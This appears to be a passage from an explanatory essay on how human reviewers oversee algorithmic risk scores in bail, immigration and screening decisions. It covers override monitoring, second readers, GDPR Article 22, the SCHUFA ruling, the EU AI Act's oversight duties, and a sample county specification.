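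A cap on how many overrides each decision-maker may make prevents some bad ones, but it also makes a family's chances depend on which families came before. The right cap is also hard to guess, because how often an override would help can depend on how many households compete for a place. In the model by Pokharel and colleagues, if need and benefit are unrelated, an override would help half the time when two households compete and nine times in ten when ten do. Reviewing the files of someone who overrides often is better than blocking their next override.

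A second reader costs more, so it makes sense to use one selectively. The best evidence comes from breast screening, where European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, reported by Kristina Lång and colleagues in 2023, two radiologists read only the images that software rated highest-risk, and one read the rest. They found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under ordinary double reading, and did 44 per cent less reading. The software also marked suspicious areas, so the trial did not test selective second reading alone. In courts, the obvious cases for a second reader are those near the cut-off and those in which the first decision-maker wants to jail a person the tool recommends releasing. The second reader should decide before seeing the first decision.

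Giving wider discretion to people with a proven record is attractive because skill differs between judges and tends to persist. The problem is proving it. Suppose 15 per cent of released people normally miss court or face a new arrest, and one judge's true rate is 12 per cent. For that 3-point advantage to be twice the standard error, the judge needs a record of about 570 releases:

0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 0.015² ≈ 567

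Many judges would need a year or more to reach that point, and they would also have to be compared with judges who have similar release rates. It may be easier to widen discretion for cases with certain facts, such as a documented illness, than for certain judges.

### When disagreeing takes more work

Requiring a reason only from people who disagree with a recommendation makes disagreeing slower than agreeing. Suppose a caseworker reviews 100 recommendations and thinks 20 are wrong. Accepting one takes a minute, and rejecting one takes six because of the explanation. Accepting 80 and rejecting 20 would therefore take 200 minutes. If the caseworker has only 150 minutes to clear all 100, there is time to reject only ten, so the caseworker accepts ten recommendations that seem wrong. The records will show a 90 per cent acceptance rate, which could be mistaken for confidence in the tool.

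If every decision took two minutes, judging all 100 cases honestly would still take 200 minutes, but caseworkers could not save time by agreeing with the recommendation. A caseworker with 150 minutes would finish 75 cases and leave a visible backlog of 25. The randomised experiment on correcting AI suggestions found that people do respond when disagreeing takes more work.

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool applies rules to immigration records and recommends which case an official should act on next, and how. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes the tool using documents the campaign group obtained after a year of information requests. Officials have to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and they have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International asks what would stop officials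 with heavy targets and backlogs from rubber-stamping the recommendations.

The Home Office told the information regulator that it has no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, and that it encourages staff to reject one when the action is not appropriate (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). It said that accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action, because staff must still enter it in the main casework system. The Home Office also says that the tool does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International replies that the training materials mention recommendations about bail conditions and deportations.

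The separate entry is a safeguard because it means accepting a recommendation also takes extra work, though an official who has already clicked "accept" may treat it as routine paperwork. The regulator accepted the Home Office's description, but it was deciding whether the department could withhold parts of the documents and did not test how carefully staff review cases. Privacy International gives no acceptance rates, so its argument relies on the system's design. The Home Office could settle much of the dispute by publishing those rates and the time staff spend on each recommendation.

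Policymakers sometimes deliberately make overrides harder in one direction than the other. Kentucky wanted judges to hesitate before setting cash bail, so it asked them for reasons only for overrides that imposed it. A legislature can defend this difference if it thinks one kind of error is worse. The difference is harder to defend when it comes from a software default that nobody chose as a policy.

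### Monitoring overrides

In 2017 Kentucky's Supreme Court asked the pretrial service to send the chief justice regular reports on how judges used the tool. A useful report needs more than each judge's override rate. The two hypothetical judges below, for example, each override 60 of 400 recommendations, or 15 per cent.

| Score | Recommendation | Judge A overrides | Judge B overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
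| 0–1 | Release | 1 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| 2–3 | Release | 9 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| 4–5 | Detention | 45 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| 6–8 | Detention | 5 of 100 | 15 of 100 |

Judge A's overrides are mostly lenient and mostly near the cut-off. If other judges show the same pattern, the cut-off may be too low. Judge B jails people with the lowest scores as readily as those just below the cut-off. Judge B may have strong private information about people in every score band, or may be reacting to something largely unrelated to risk, and a reviewer can tell which only by reading the case files. Small differences between judges' override rates mean little, because a judge whose true rate is 15 per cent will often record anywhere from 8 to 22 overrides in 100 cases by chance.

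The agency can then compare outcomes. Suppose 30 in 100 people who score 4 or 5 normally miss a hearing or are arrested again. If only 8 of the 45 people Judge A released (18 per cent) miss a hearing or are arrested again, the judge may be choosing well. But with 45 people, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 12 points, so the agency should wait for another year's cases.

When a judge jails someone whom the tool recommended releasing, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned to court, but an analyst can still test the judge's reason. Suppose a judge jails people because they have no telephone number. The analyst can look at people without one whom other judges released. If they returned to court as often as others with the same score, the reason is poor. This comparison works best when the court assigns cases to judges at random. Override forms should therefore record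 a specific fact, which an analyst can test in this way, rather than accept a vague reason such as "danger".

Staff should see the results privately, including what happened to everyone they released. Otherwise they mostly hear about failures, and Angelova and colleagues found that one unrelated violent arrest could make the weaker bail judges harsher. Regularly showing staff that most people came back to court might counteract that, although no trial has tested it.

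*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding the tool must not harm staff members' careers. Monitoring can easily violate this condition. If managers rank staff by speed or by agreement with the tool, the monitoring will lead staff to agree with it. The paper also recommends training people on cases in which the tool is known to be wrong. Because the right answers are known, the agency can also use these cases to measure over-reliance directly.

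### What European law requires

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises, all with safeguards. For contracts and consent, the safeguards include the right to have a person intervene and to contest the decision. A separate directive contains a similar rule for police and criminal justice.

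The word "solely" appeared to let an organisation avoid the rule by having a member of staff give final approval. The EU's Court of Justice limited this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA declined to explain how it had weighted the person's data, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's argument, neither company would have had to give the applicant an explanation, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender did not know how the score worked.

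By the same reasoning, a public agency cannot rely only on a manual that allows staff to disagree with the score. If they almost never do, a court could find that the score determines the outcome. Acceptance rates and evidence that staff really consider cases would then matter legally. The person who requested the IPIC documents argued that the tool may fall under Article 22, while the Home Office says that a person reviews every recommendation. British courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA judgment, because it came after Brexit.

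The EU's AI Act goes further and regulates the quality of oversight. Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the result. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police and border agencies can be exempt. A points sheet that officers add up by hand probably falls outside the Act, which does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

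These duties are not yet in force for most of the tools that public agencies use. An amendment published in July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in law enforcement, education and employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the delay covers the sections containing Articles 14 and 26. The Act takes full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

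Enforcing the duty will be difficult. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that overseers must protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy. In its hiring example, a supplier may build its tool to meet a statistical measure of fairness, but the employer's overseer has to apply EU discrimination law, which depends more on context and judges' intuition. If the overseer accepts a recommendation that later looks unfair, a regulator can show automation bias only by comparing that decision with the one an unbiased person would have made, and people may not agree on what that would have been.

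### Can people do what the law expects?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that staff be free to override the algorithm, and some required that the human contribution be meaningful. All of them relied on people being able to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, but Green found that most of the evidence suggested they can't. People follow wrong advice, reject right advice, and often do no better when they are given an explanation of the algorithm's advice.

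Green also argues that promising human oversight makes it easier to adopt a tool that is not good enough to use, and that when the tool fails, the blame falls on a front-line worker instead of the people who bought it. Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and the public would have to approve the plan.

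Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, but treats this as a problem of institutional design. Courts and parliaments also depend on fallible people, and manage them with group decisions, limited terms and a duty to give reasons. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, say an overseer needs the power to change the result, access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions. Under these conditions, Green's evidence would count against the way agencies usually arrange oversight, but not against every possible arrangement.

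Later experiments support both sides. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) tested 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany on a task close to the one Article 14 sets. The professionals followed a discriminatory AI's advice as often as that of an AI built to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

*Better Together?*, a field experiment on child protection investigations, however, found that workers with the algorithm produced smaller gaps by race, ethnicity, gender and social and economic status than either workers alone or the algorithm alone. The researchers observed workers with and without the algorithm, but estimated what the algorithm would have done without workers.

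These workers had real files, professional training and responsibility for the decision, while participants in most of the laboratory studies had little beyond what was on the screen. That probably explains part of the difference. But the workers were deciding cases, and nobody had asked them to find faults in the algorithm, so the result is good evidence that people can add something to a tool but weaker evidence that a person appointed to catch its errors will catch them. Green's demand for proof in advance still applies, because an agency cannot assume which group its own staff will resemble more.

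### A specification for Ruben's county

Suppose Ruben's county scores 6,000 people a year and has ten judges. It could adopt these rules.

| Part of the process | Rule |
|---|---|
| Before the score | The judge reads the answers and documents, then picks "release", "detain" or "unsure". The software locks the entry. |
| The screen | It shows the risk both ways ("30 in 100 missed a hearing or were arrested again, 70 did not"), the recommendation, and the facts that the score leaves out. |
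| The decision | The judge selects the fact that mattered most and marks its place in the file, whether following the tool or overriding it. |
| Second reader | A second judge reads the case the same day if the first wants to jail someone the tool would release. Second judges also read a random 5 per cent of cases in which the first followed the tool. |
| Disagreement | The more lenient decision stands. |
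| Limits | There is no cap, and override rates play no part in appraisals. |
| Practice | Every three months each judge decides four practice files, at least one of which has a wrong score. |
| Repair | If 20 overrides in three months cite the same fact, the county must review that question on the sheet. |
| Suspension | The county withdraws the recommendation if the failure rate at any common score moves more than 5 points from the rate on the screen. |

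The county chose the lenient tie-break as a matter of policy, to guard most against needless jail, an error that cannot be seen in its records. The random 5 per cent stops judges from escaping scrutiny by always agreeing. The 5-point limit suits scores with about 400 released people a year, because chance alone would rarely move a 30 per cent rate that far in a group of that size.

If judges make 500 harsh overrides and 900 lenient ones a year, they follow the tool in the other 4,600 cases. Second judges would then read the 500 harsh overrides and 5 per cent of the 4,600 (230 cases), for a total of 730 cases a year. At ten minutes each, that is about 122 hours, or 12 hours per judge.

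Nobody has tested this combination, so the county should begin by using it on half of its court days, chosen at random. After a year, it can compare the two groups of days on how many people it jailed, how many missed a hearing or were arrested again, and how often two judges agreed about the same file. To measure agreement, a second judge would have to read a random sample of cases from both groups.

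Under these rules, the judge who releases Ruben would select the missed hearing as the deciding fact and mark the hospital's discharge letter. No second judge would need to read the case, because the override is lenient. If twenty such letters arrived within three months, the county would have to review its question about missed hearings.
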